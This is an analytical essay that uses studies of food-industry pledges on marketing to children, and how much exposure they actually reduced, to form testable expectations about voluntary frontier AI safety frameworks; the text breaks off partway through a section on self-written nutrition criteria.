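# What independent audits of food marketing pledges predict about frontier AI safety frameworks

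## Food marketing pledges and AI safety frameworks

A food marketing pledge is a promise, written by food companies or their trade association, to limit the advertising of unhealthy food to children. A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and address those risks. The two are alike in that the company making the promise also writes the standard, chooses what the promise covers and largely reports on its own performance.

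The first food marketing pledges date from 2005 and 2006, and independent researchers have spent nearly twenty years checking them against data on the marketing children see. The first frontier AI safety framework appeared in September 2023, and no comparable body of outside evidence on frameworks exists yet. The food record is therefore only a possible guide to how frameworks will turn out. Because it contains no data on AI models, any conclusion about frameworks drawn from it is an inference that evidence about AI could overturn.

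### How the pledges arose

Food advertising became a health issue in the early 2000s because of two systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question. *An analysis of the content of food industry pledges on marketing to children* (Hawkes and Harris, 2011) reports that a British review found an association between television food advertising and what children know about food, which foods they prefer and how they behave. A review for the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, confirmed the result. By then, the World Health Organization (WHO) had called on companies to act.

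Threats of legislation accompanied the scientific findings. The Institute of Medicine wanted companies to shift their marketing to children away from products high in sugar, salt and fat, and recommended that Congress legislate if they didn't do so voluntarily. In 2005 the EU's health commissioner told the industry to stop advertising directly to children or face legislation. Britain introduced regulations restricting food advertising aimed at children under 16, and advertisers elsewhere worried that their own governments would do the same.

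The American response was the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI). The Council of Better Business Bureaus and ten large advertisers, including Coca-Cola, General Mills, Kraft, McDonald's and PepsiCo, created the programme in 2006, according to *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)*, an account by BBB National Programs, which now runs it. The programme now has 21 signatories (companies that have joined a pledge), which BBB National Programs says account for the vast majority of food advertising directed to children in the United States. Each signatory pledges that its advertising primarily directed to children under 13 will either show no food or show only products that meet the programme's nutrition criteria. The criteria cap calories, saturated fat, sodium and added sugars, and require minimum amounts of certain nutrients and food groups.

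The EU Pledge followed in 2007 and became the model for pledges in developing countries. Canada's initiative has almost the same name as the American one. Australia got two pledges in 2009, one for grocery manufacturers and one for fast-food chains. The International Food and Beverage Alliance (IFBA), an association of multinational companies, has a pledge that applies wherever its members do business. By the end of 2009, eight companies had made global commitments under it: Coca-Cola, General Mills, Kellogg's, Kraft, Mars, Nestlé, PepsiCo and Unilever.

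Where companies made pledges corresponds fairly closely to where they faced political pressure. The developing countries where companies had made national pledges by 2009 were Brazil, Thailand and South Africa, and all three had proposals for regulation. Hawkes and Harris concluded that public health concerns were not the main reason pledges differed, though they labelled their explanations of the differences as speculation. The industry may sincerely act first where people complain most, or it may want to prevent legislation, and the texts of the pledges alone cannot show which.

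### What a pledge contains

Between April and December 2009, Hawkes and Harris collected every pledge they could find and broke each one down into its definitions. They found thirteen pledges by fifty-two companies. Nine of the pledges were national, two regional and two global. Ten required each signatory to publish its own commitment, which could be stricter than the shared pledge, and the companies had published eighty-two of these commitments.

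Food and advertising companies already had long-standing codes of conduct, but those governed the content of advertisements, such as how they could address a child. A pledge restricts which foods a company may advertise to children. It therefore needs to define "child" and "media aimed at children", list the marketing channels and techniques it covers, and set a test for which foods the company may advertise.

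All but one of the thirteen pledges defined a child as someone under 12. The exception, the Australian fast-food pledge, went up to 14, and the American programme has since moved to under 13. Ten pledges applied only where children made up at least half of the audience, or in some cases more than half. Individual companies could set this audience-share threshold lower. Mars counted any medium with a child audience above 25 percent, and Coca-Cola moved from 50 to 35 percent in 2010.

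All thirteen pledges covered television, and most also covered print, radio, schools and advertising on other companies' websites. Six pledges, including the EU and IFBA pledges, covered only advertising. None restricted packaging or brand characters, the cartoon figures that belong to a product. None covered displays in shops and restaurants either, although a few companies included limited restrictions on these displays in their own commitments.

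The food test varied most. Nine pledges let companies exempt foods that met nutrient limits, and the companies generally set those limits themselves. Hawkes and Harris counted twenty-nine different sets of limits. A common one allowed 480 milligrams of sodium and 12 grams of added sugar per serving, but serving sizes differed. One maker used 30 grams for its breakfast cereals in Europe, while General Mills used 26 to 50 grams in the United States. The same limits could therefore allow different foods. In four of its commitments, Kellogg's set a higher sodium limit for one brand of waffle, and waffles were the only product with that much sodium that it advertised to children. However, twenty-one commitments had no nutrient exemption and restricted marketing of nearly everything the company sold.

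Membership was voluntary, so the pledges did not cover every company. Eight of the largest food companies had each joined between seven and eleven pledges, but Heinz and Tyson Foods, both among the world's fifteen largest, had joined none. An Australian study cited by Hawkes and Harris found that fourteen of the forty-one companies advertising food to children on television took part in the national programme.

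Hawkes and Harris called the growth of the pledges "impressive", noted that all of them were publicly available online, and found that several had become stricter within a few years. But they thought the industry had "a long way to go" before its pledges would comprehensively reduce children's exposure to food marketing. Hawkes did the content analysis herself, with Harris's guidance, and she was not a neutral observer, having chaired the committee that advised the WHO on food marketing. The study examines what companies promised in 2009, and readers can check most of it against the pledge texts. Finding out whether the companies kept their promises, or whether children saw fewer advertisements, would require other data.

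### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of an AI safety framework in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September, its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability, specified the safeguards each level would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the if-then form spread to other developers.

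Under a framework of this type, the developer first picks its risk domains, the kinds of severe harm it will watch for. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each domain, the developer works out a threat model, which is a plausible route from the model's abilities to a catastrophe. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. It then runs evaluations, which are tests meant to draw out everything the model can do, since a test that underestimates the model could fail to show that it has reached the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards that limit what users can get out of the model or protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. The framework also covers governance, meaning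 who inside the company makes decisions, who outside it can review its work, and how the framework is changed.

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A High model needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A "Critical" model, such as one that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, needs them while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models behind these levels.

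Companies define their thresholds differently even within one domain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three leading American developers on cyber thresholds. OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold.

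The most complete inventory is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers twelve frameworks. All twelve contained deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. The more demanding commitments were somewhat rarer than the procedural ones, though the tally shows only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how binding it is.

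### How frameworks spread

Only a few developers had safety frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains the central promise that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies were to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how they had chosen them. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. One sentence in the text matters for anyone who hopes to audit a framework: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

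By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025.

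Coverage among the leading developers is much the same in 2026, and as with the food pledges, some large companies are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers and uses evidence up to early June. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published or updated frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai had both promised frameworks in Seoul.

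Companies keep revising their frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, includes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with provision for external review. Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 in April. In May OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

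### Compliance and exposure

Two quantities run through the food research, and people often mistake one for the other. The compliance rate is the share of cases within a promise's scope that meet the promise's own criteria:

compliance rate = compliant cases ÷ cases in scope

Scope means the media, audiences and products that a promise covers. A case might be one advertisement in one children's programme. If signatories ran 1,000 food advertisements in programmes that a pledge covers, and 980 were for foods the pledge allows, the compliance rate is 98 percent. This rate excludes advertisements in programmes the pledge does not cover.

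Exposure is the number of advertisements that children actually see, wherever they appear. To calculate it, a researcher takes each advertisement, counts the children who saw it, and adds up the counts:

exposure = children who saw advertisement 1 + children who saw advertisement 2 + … and so on for every advertisement

Television research usually expresses this relative to the number of children in the population, in gross rating points:

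gross rating points = 100 × exposure ÷ number of children

An average of one advertisement seen per child equals 100 gross rating points. "Gross" means that repeat viewings count each time. In a country with a million children, an advertisement that 250,000 of them see is worth 25 points, and four such advertisements are worth 100. The average doesn't show how viewing is spread across children, since those 100 points could come from every child seeing one advertisement or from a quarter of the children seeing all four.

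A company can comply fully with a pledge without reducing children's exposure, as an invented example shows. Among the same million children, a company advertises a sugary cereal ten times in a cartoon and ten times in a family talent show. The cartoon has 60,000 child viewers, who make up most of its audience. The talent show has 300,000, but they are only 15 percent of its audience. Exposure to the cereal advertisements is 600,000 plus 3,000,000 viewings, or 360 points. The company then joins a pledge with a 50 percent audience-share threshold. It replaces all ten cartoon spots with advertisements for a yoghurt that meets the criteria and buys two extra cereal spots in the talent show. Its compliance rate is now 100 percent, but twelve cereal spots with 300,000 child viewers each still produce 3,600,000 viewings, or 360 points.

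The example shows that companies can have a high compliance rate, without cheating, while nothing changes for children. Compliance and the effect on children therefore need to be measured separately. The example is not evidence that real companies behave this way.

The compliance rate is fairly easy to adapt to safety frameworks. It becomes the share of covered model releases for which the developer ran the tests and installed the safeguards it had promised. Exposure is harder to adapt because nobody has an agreed count of how much danger reaches the public, and Bengio and colleagues point to the shortage of shared metrics for how well safeguards work in practice. Anterola and colleagues come close to a counterpart for misuse. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success, then compare the total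 with and without AI. They also adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. Like exposure, the result describes what happens in the world, whether or not a developer's promise covers it. But they say their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of release conditions are illustrative guesses, so the method does not yet measure actual risk.

### The parts of the comparison

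Both kinds of promise come apart into the same five working parts.

| Part | In a food pledge | In an AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria: the standard that sorts acceptable cases from unacceptable ones | Nutrition limits | Capability thresholds |
| Scope: what the promise applies to | Media, ages, audience shares, products | Models, risk domains, stages of development and use |
| Measurement of compliance | Company self-assessments, checks by the pledge's own office, independent audits | Company evaluations and risk reports, some external review |
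| Revision | New editions of the pledge or of a company's commitment | New versions of the framework |
| Enforcement: what follows a breach | Action by the pledge's office or by other signatories, or a government's threat to legislate | Internal governance and, in some places, law |

An independent audit here means a check by people whom the companies making the promises neither chose nor paid, using data and criteria that those companies do not control. In food research, the criteria usually come from a nutrient profile model, which is a scoring rule that classes foods as healthier or less healthy. Government or health bodies develop most of these models. With such a rule, an auditor can check whether an advertised food is unhealthy by an outside standard, as well as whether it meets the company's own, but AI has no rule with comparable authority.

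An audit finding about one part of the food pledges supports an expectation about the same part of the AI frameworks only if that part works similarly in both industries, which may not be true of every part. The safeguard is to state each expectation so that it can turn out wrong, with a measure, a data source, a date, and a result that would refute it. A forecast that a new food pledge "will not do much" has none of these. A testable version would be that, three years after the pledge takes effect, children's gross rating points for foods that fail the government's nutrient profile model will have fallen by less than a tenth, according to television audience panels. A fall of a tenth or more would refute it.

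## Whether children saw less advertising for unhealthy food

American children see far fewer television advertisements for food, including unhealthy food, than they did a decade ago. The pledge probably explains only a small part of the fall over the whole decade. Companies that made no pledge also reached far fewer children, because children were watching much less television.

The most useful figures come from *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used ratings for five years between 2013 and 2022 from the audience measurement company Nielsen, whose sample averaged 41,000 American households. They counted advertisements for food, drinks and restaurants in all programmes except Spanish-language ones, whether or not the pledge covered them. They checked the food and drink products against limits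 on saturated fat, trans fat, sugar and sodium that four US government agencies proposed in 2011.

The average child aged 2 to 5 saw 4,611 food-related advertisements in 2013 and 1,035 in 2022, a fall of 77.6 percent. For children aged 6 to 11, the number fell from 4,860 to 1,046. The share of food and drink advertisements that were for unhealthy products fell much less over the same period, from 80.4 percent to 68.9 percent of those the younger group saw.

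Multiplying those shares by the number of food and drink advertisements gives roughly 2,400 unhealthy ones per child in 2013 and 380 in 2022. Almost all of that drop came from children seeing fewer food and drink advertisements overall. With the 2013 mix of products, the 2022 figure would have been about 440, so the healthier mix accounts for only about 60 fewer advertisements a year. These estimates leave out restaurants because their advertisements often didn't show dishes specific enough to classify. Fast-food advertising fell least of any category, from 1,036 advertisements to 377, and by 2022 it made up 36 percent of the food and drink advertisements the younger children saw.

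### How much of the fall the pledge explains

Powell and colleagues also split the advertisements by whether the company belonged to the CFBAI, the American pledge. They define children's programmes as those where children aged 2 to 11 make up at least 35 percent of the audience. These are their figures for children aged 2 to 5, in advertisements seen per year:

| | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 | Change, 2013 to 2022 |
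|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes, signatories | 2,727 | 1,511 | 436 | −84.0% |
| All programmes, non-signatories | 1,884 | 1,699 | 598 | −68.2% |
| All programmes, total | 4,611 | 3,210 | 1,035 | −77.6% |
| Children's programmes, signatories | 1,238 | 454 | 24 | −98.0% |
| Children's programmes, non-signatories | 465 | 438 | 59 | −87.2% |

The non-signatories give a rough idea of what would have happened without the pledge. Powell and colleagues did not estimate the pledge's contribution, so the following calculation is not theirs, though it uses their numbers. It assumes that without the pledge, signatories' advertisements would have fallen at the same rate as everyone else's:

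expected signatory advertisements in 2022 = 2,727 × (598 ÷ 1,884) ≈ 866

extra fall = 866 − 436 = 430

share of the total fall = 430 ÷ (4,611 − 1,035) ≈ 12 percent

The same calculation gives 10 percent for children aged 6 to 11. It gives about 15 percent for the younger group when limited to unhealthy food and drink, excluding restaurants.

A supporter of the pledge could point out that by 2022 signatories were showing young children half as many advertisements as the comparison predicts, 436 instead of 866. That is a large difference in the companies' behaviour, but if the comparison is right, about seven-eighths of the fall in the advertising children saw would have happened without the pledge.

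The result also depends heavily on the end year. By 2018, signatories' advertisements had fallen 45 percent and non-signatories' only 10 percent. The calculation for 2013 to 2018 gives an extra fall of about 950 advertisements, or 68 percent of the total fall up to then, so someone evaluating the pledge in 2018 would have had good reason to call it the main cause. Over the next four years, the two groups' advertisements fell by similar proportions, 71 and 65 percent. The most likely explanation is that signatories cut back first, and the decline of television then removed most of the advertisements they would otherwise still have been running.

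### Why non-signatories are an imperfect control

Companies chose whether to join the pledge, and those that joined sell different products from those that did not. Advertising fell 87 percent for cereal and 64 percent for fast food, so some of the gap between signatories and non-signatories could reflect their products. No full-service restaurants belonged to the pledge, yet their advertisements fell from 577 to 106, or 81.7 percent, nearly as much as the signatories' did.

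Signatories also placed a larger share of their advertisements in children's programmes (45 percent in 2013, against 25 percent for non-signatories), and those programmes lost advertisements fastest regardless of the advertiser. Calculating the extra fall separately for children's programmes and for all others, then adding the results, reduces it from 430 to about 287, or 8 percent of the total. More than half of those 287 were in the other programmes, where signatories had mostly promised nothing. Companies that stopped promoting a cereal to children may have stopped promoting it everywhere, or they may have been moving their budgets off television faster than other companies for unrelated reasons.

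Membership has also changed, and each company that joins or leaves alters the groups of both members and non-members. According to BBB National Programs' *CFBAI 2024 Annual Report*, participation has more than doubled since 2007, and Ferrara Candy, which makes Nerds and Laffy Taffy, joined in late 2023.

Non-signatories may also have reacted to the pledge, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. The calculation understates the pledge's effect if they cut back because signatories had made advertising sweets to children look disreputable, and overstates it if they bought advertising slots that signatories had given up.

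Finally, companies created the programme in 2006 but the calculation starts in 2013, so it leaves out anything the pledge achieved in its first seven years. There is no sign of a large early fall, though. Powell and colleagues note that children aged 2 to 11 still saw more than 4,000 food-related advertisements a year in 2009, and both age groups saw more than that in 2013.

These problems give the 12 percent estimate a wide and unknown margin of error, but none of them shows that it is too high or too low. Powell and colleagues could not test their own figures for statistical significance either, because Nielsen supplied totals without the underlying household data.

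When there is no outside group for comparison, researchers can compare results with the trend before a pledge. The Global Food Research Program's *Industry Self-regulation*, a review strongly critical of voluntary measures, describes two such cases. In 2007, sixteen American food manufacturers pledged to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year by 2012, and they appeared to cut 6.4 trillion. But purchases from these companies had already been declining, and the improvement was smaller than the earlier trend would have predicted. In 2011, Walmart promised to make its food healthier. The calories, sugar and sodium in its customers' purchases fell afterwards, but they had been falling since the early 2000s, and the decline seems to have slowed once the initiative began.

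A pledge can also have little effect because the companies making it already did little of what it restricts. UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017* (2017) examined a separate pledge by confectionery companies, launched in 2016, not to direct any advertising to children under 12. The companies complied, but they had advertised little before the pledge, so it had little effect on how many advertisements for sweets children saw.

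### The industry's 98 percent

BBB National Programs, which runs the American pledge, reports in *Food Advertising to Children Has Changed. Good Policy Requires Recognizing That* that children aged 6 to 11 saw 1,745 food-related advertisements on children's programmes in 2013 and 52 in 2022. It attributes the drop to a 98 percent cut by signatories, and argues that the change "didn't happen because children stopped watching TV" but because companies chose to improve.

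The numbers are correct and match those of Powell and colleagues. The number of signatories' advertisements a child saw on these programmes fell from 1,293 to 27. But non-signatories' advertisements on the same programmes also fell, from 452 to 25, or 94.5 percent. If signatories' advertisements had fallen at that rate, a child would have seen about 72 of them in 2022 instead of 27. That is a difference of 45 advertisements, compared with a combined fall of nearly 1,700 for both groups.

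Children probably saw less of this advertising partly because they watched less television. At the end of 2013, American children aged 2 to 11 watched more than 24 hours of television a week, according to Kidscreen's *Nielsen* (2015). By late 2016, The Columbian reported, they were watching about 17 hours of live television a week. Children's viewing of traditional television fell by 53 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to MoffettNathanson research cited in MediaPost's *Streaming, Video Gaming Remain Strong In June, Kids TV Screen Time Rises*. Applying that percentage to the 2016 figure gives about 8 hours a week, a third of the 2013 level. This estimate is rough because the three sources may define viewing differently and it omits several years of decline.

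Children's channels did even worse. *Kids aren't engaging with TV how they used to* (YPulse, 2024) cites Nielsen data showing that ratings among viewers aged 2 to 17 fell 86 percent for Nickelodeon and 90 percent for Disney Channel. An advertiser could have kept buying the same slots on those channels and still lost most of its child audience.

The evidence for the industry's view is better in the earlier years. Between 2013 and 2018, the number of advertisements that children aged 2 to 5 saw on children's programmes fell 63 percent for signatories and only 6 percent for non-signatories. Falling audiences can't explain this gap, because both groups advertised on the same kind of programme. The advertised products also improved. In 2013, 92 percent of signatories' food and drink advertisements on children's programmes were for products that were unhealthy by the government agencies' limits.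 By 2022 that share had fallen to 51.5 percent, while the share for non-signatories had fallen only from 80.7 to 73.7 percent. BBB National Programs (2025) reports that about 80 percent of signatories no longer advertise any food in media directed mainly at children.

The companies' choice explains only part of the 98 percent cut, and it mattered most while children were still watching. By 2022 only 8 percent of the food advertisements that the younger children saw came from children's programmes, so even the full cut is little evidence about the advertising they saw during other programmes.

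Advertising may still have reached children in other ways as they watched less television. Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025) found that children aged 8 and under still spent about two and a half hours a day on screens, with less traditional television and more gaming. How much food advertising they see on screens is disputed. BBB National Programs cites recent studies that found almost none on the most popular platforms for children, while Powell and colleagues cite studies from other countries that estimated 1,560 to 2,461 food marketing messages a year.

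### What the wider research found

The American data cover one pledge. The WHO commissioned Boyland, McGale and colleagues to collect every study, across countries, of policies that restrict food marketing to children, whether voluntary or imposed by governments. Their review, *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing* (2022), includes 44 studies from a search up to March 2020. All were observational, meaning that the researchers measured what happened without controlling who was subject to a policy.

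Thirty-three of the studies compared children's exposure to food marketing with and without a policy. Boyland and colleagues could not average the results because the studies measured different things. Some counted advertisements per hour, others counted viewings, and one scored the nutritional quality of products on brand websites. They therefore used vote counting, which meant picking the most comprehensive result from each study, determining the direction of the effect, and counting how many studies found an effect in each direction.

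Of the 33 studies, 13 favoured the policy (3 clearly, 10 possibly), 6 found no difference, and 14 pointed to more or worse marketing under the policy (3 clearly, 11 possibly). Boyland and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the bottom grade on a standard four-step scale, mainly because the studies disagreed so much. They added that because the scale was designed with randomised trials in mind, it can rate this kind of research too low.

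Vote counting is crude. A policy that cut exposure by 2 percent gets the same vote as one that cut it by 60 percent. One of the three clear successes measured advertising for a single product, bubble gum, and it counts as much as a study of all food advertising in a country. "Possibly" often means that the original researchers ran no statistical test. The votes also aren't independent, since 14 of the 44 studies concerned the same American pledge.

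A study's design also strongly influenced its vote. Based on the review's descriptions of the 33 studies, all 13 favourable votes came from comparisons of the situation before and after a policy, while 11 of the 14 unfavourable votes came from comparisons of signatories with non-signatories. Two earlier before-and-after studies by Powell's own group counted as possible successes for the American pledge, but the group's third study, which compared signatories with non-signatories, counted as a possible failure.

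Each design is prone to a different error. Signatories tend to be large companies that sell a lot of cereal, sweets and snacks to families, so even without a pledge they may advertise more unhealthy food to children than other companies do. Comparing the two groups at a single point in time can therefore make a pledge look harmful just because the biggest advertisers signed it. Boyland and colleagues make this point, and consider before-and-after studies more informative. But the results of those studies also reflect everything else that changed in the meantime, including how much television children watched. The 12 percent calculation combines the two designs by comparing how much each group changed. This removes the fixed differences between the groups, but not every difference in their trends.

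Voluntary measures did worse than mandatory ones. Boyland and colleagues found significantly more undesirable than desirable results for voluntary measures, but not for government rules. By the same sorting of the 33 studies, 8 of the 26 on voluntary measures favoured the policy, compared with 5 of the 7 on mandatory rules. Part of that gap comes from the study designs. A law applies to every company, so nobody can test it by comparing signatories with non-signatories, the design that produced most of the unfavourable results. However, four studies compared the two approaches directly, and they also tended to favour mandatory rules.

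### Malaysia, Austria and a comparison of 22 countries

Newer studies have not settled whether children saw less advertising for unhealthy food. *Scrutinizing the impact of two self-regulation policies on unhealthy food marketing* (Ong, Sameeha and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of two popular channels in Malaysia from 2012 and 2022, using a WHO nutrient profile model to classify the products. Malaysia has had a voluntary guideline on fast-food advertising since 2008, and food companies launched a pledge there in 2013. The rate of unhealthy food advertisements fell slightly, from 3.78 to 3.34 an hour on each channel. But during the five hours of the day when most children were watching, it rose 24 percent, from 3.73 to 4.63.

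The small overall fall may not be real, because in 2022 the channels also carried 0.36 advertisements an hour that showed only a food company's brand and no product. The researchers could not class these as healthy or unhealthy, and there were none in 2012. Fast-food advertisements rose from 0.21 to 1.33 an hour. The Malaysian manufacturers' federation had claimed that 98 percent of signatories complied with the pledge. Unlike the American 98 percent, this is a compliance rate, and it could be accurate even though unhealthy advertising at peak times increased.

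Ong and colleagues conclude that self-regulation has failed in Malaysia. Their data show that a lot of unhealthy advertising still aired under self-regulation when children were watching. The data are weaker evidence about what the pledge changed, because the study has no comparison group and the advertising might have grown even more without the pledge. The study also counts advertisements broadcast, so it doesn't show whether the number of children watching each one rose or fell.

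*Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria* (Moll, Meidlinger and colleagues, 2026) covers 360 hours of television recorded in December 2022 on five channels popular with children and teenagers. The Austrian advertising industry had revised its voluntary code the year before. Of the 1,548 food advertisements recorded, 81.8 percent were for products that companies should not market to children under the WHO's European nutrient profile model.

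An earlier team had found 1,919 food advertisements in 360 hours of Austrian television in 2014, so the number had fallen by 19 percent by 2022. But the two studies can't show whether the advertised products became healthier, because they classified foods differently. The earlier team sorted foods with Austria's food pyramid and checked child-directed advertisements against the industry's own EU Pledge criteria, and its percentages can't be converted to the WHO model's. Moll and colleagues acknowledge the differences in method but still judge that Austrian television had "changed little in almost a decade". That judgement is reasonable as a description of how common unhealthy advertising was in 2022, but less reliable as a measurement of change. The EU Pledge was also already in force in 2014, so the earlier study doesn't show what Austrian advertising was like without self-regulation.

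*Global benchmarking of children's exposure to television advertising of unhealthy foods* (Kelly, Vandevijvere and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison. It pooled more than 11,000 hours of television recorded in 22 countries between 2008 and 2017, and used the WHO's European model to classify the advertised foods. At children's peak viewing times, countries with a voluntary industry code had 3.8 unhealthy food advertisements per channel per hour, compared with 2.6 in countries with no policy, a statistically significant difference.

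Critics of self-regulation often cite this result, but it doesn't show that voluntary codes make things worse. Except for Britain, the study has data from only one point in time for each country, so it can't show whether advertising in the other countries rose or fell after a code took effect. Only six countries with codes and four without any policy had the audience data needed for the comparison. Hawkes and Harris also found that companies made pledges mainly where they faced political pressure, which may have been greatest where there was already a lot of advertising.

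The timing of the recordings is a problem for two of the countries counted as having codes. Colombia's code began in 2013, but its recordings date from 2012, so it belongs in the group without codes. Malaysia's recordings date from 2013, the year its pledge began, so the pledge had little time to have an effect. The study does establish that voluntary codes had not brought unhealthy advertising down to a low level in these countries. Canada, which had an industry code outside Quebec, had 13.4 unhealthy advertisements an hour at peak times, more than any other country with comparable data.

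### An expectation about AI frameworks

AI developers with safety frameworks may well show that their safeguards have improved since they adopted them. The food record suggests comparing that improvement with the change over the same period at developers with weak frameworks or none. All developers can learn from published research on making models refuse dangerous requests, and all have customers and governments to satisfy. These shared causes could improve safeguards regardless of frameworks, just as the decline of television reduced the food advertising children saw. The improvement credited to frameworks will therefore probably shrink a good deal once there is a comparison group.

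Outside tests of safeguards would provide a usable measure. Testers whom the developers neither chose nor paid would try to get each developer's best public model to answer a private list of dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. They would use the same methods and the same effort on every model. The failure rate would be the share of requests for which they obtained useful help. They would have to test the service that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

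The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index allows a comparison between the five developers with frameworks and the four without a full one (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai). Each developer should stay in its original group even if it later adopts or drops a framework, because changes in membership complicate the food comparison.

If testers measure both groups in mid-2027 and again at the end of 2028, the average failure rate of the group without full frameworks should fall at least half as much, in percentage terms, as that of the group with them. In the American food data, non-signatories' advertisements fell 68 percent and signatories' fell 84 percent, a ratio of about four-fifths. A lower threshold makes sense for AI because the groups are so small.

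For instance, the failure rate of developers with frameworks might fall from 20 to 5 percent, a relative drop of 75 percent. A fall from 60 to 30 percent in the other group (a 50 percent drop) would then fit the expectation, but a fall from 60 to 45 percent (a 25 percent drop) would refute it. If developers with frameworks did not improve, the test would be inconclusive.

If the prediction holds, that would not prove frameworks useless, because developers without them may have copied safeguards that frameworks prompted others to build. If it fails, that would be good evidence that developers with frameworks are doing something the rest are not, although the two groups might also differ in money, staff or the laws they face.

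## Who writes the criteria

A company that writes its own nutrition criteria can keep its pledge in full and still advertise mostly unhealthy food. In *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods* (2009), Kunkel, McKinley and Wright examined 381 food advertisements by signatories of the American pledge, three years after it began. Every advertisement met the criteria of the company that ran it, but 68 percent were for food that an outside classification put in its least healthy category.

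Stricter enforcement would not have helped, because the signatories had done what they promised. The American and Canadian programmes later replaced each company's own limits with uniform ones. Industry still wrote the new limits, but no company could tailor them to its own products alone. The change therefore gives some evidence on whether shared criteria work better.

### How a cereal passes one test and fails another

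Suppose a cereal maker sets its own limit at 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams, while independent nutritionists set theirs at 20. A cereal with 30 grams exceeds the nutritionists' limit, but every advertisement for it counts as compliant because the cereal meets the company's own limit.

Industry criteria can be looser than public ones. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, compared the American programme's criteria with those of public bodies. The programme allows up to 12 grams of added sugar per serving of cereal. The nutrient profile model of the WHO's European office allows 12.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and Chilean law allows 10.

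The programme publishes a list of products that meet its criteria and that signatories say they may advertise to children. The median cereal on the 2020 list had about 31 grams of added sugar per 100 grams, roughly two and a half times the WHO limit. The programme's limit of 12 grams per serving also comes to about 31 grams per 100 for a 39-gram serving, so many of these cereals are probably close to that limit. For sweet snacks, the programme allows 9 grams of added sugar per serving, while the WHO model allows none.

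The programme also requires useful nutrients or ingredients such as whole grain, but the median listed cereal failed the British government's nutrient profile model even with credit for its fibre and protein. The model counts calories, saturated fat, sugar and sodium against a food, and fibre, protein, fruit, vegetables and nuts in its favour. Jensen and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). British rules bar advertising a food to children if it scores 62 or lower on this scale, and the median listed cereal scored 46.

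### Shared criteria in Canada

Canadian signatories developed uniform nutrition criteria in 2014 and had fully applied them by December 2015. The criteria cover eight product categories, and the signatories promised not to advertise sweets, chocolate or soft drinks to children at all. *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry’s self-established uniform nutrition criteria* (Potvin Kent, Smith and colleagues, 2018) compared advertising on 27 Toronto stations in May 2013 and May 2016. It used a random tenth of the programmes in which children aged 2 to 11 made up at least 35 percent of the audience, the level at which most signatories' promises applied.

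This is the share of food advertisements that the British model classes as less healthy:

| | May 2013 | May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 93.3% | 78.5% |
| Non-signatories | 80.2% | 80.0% |

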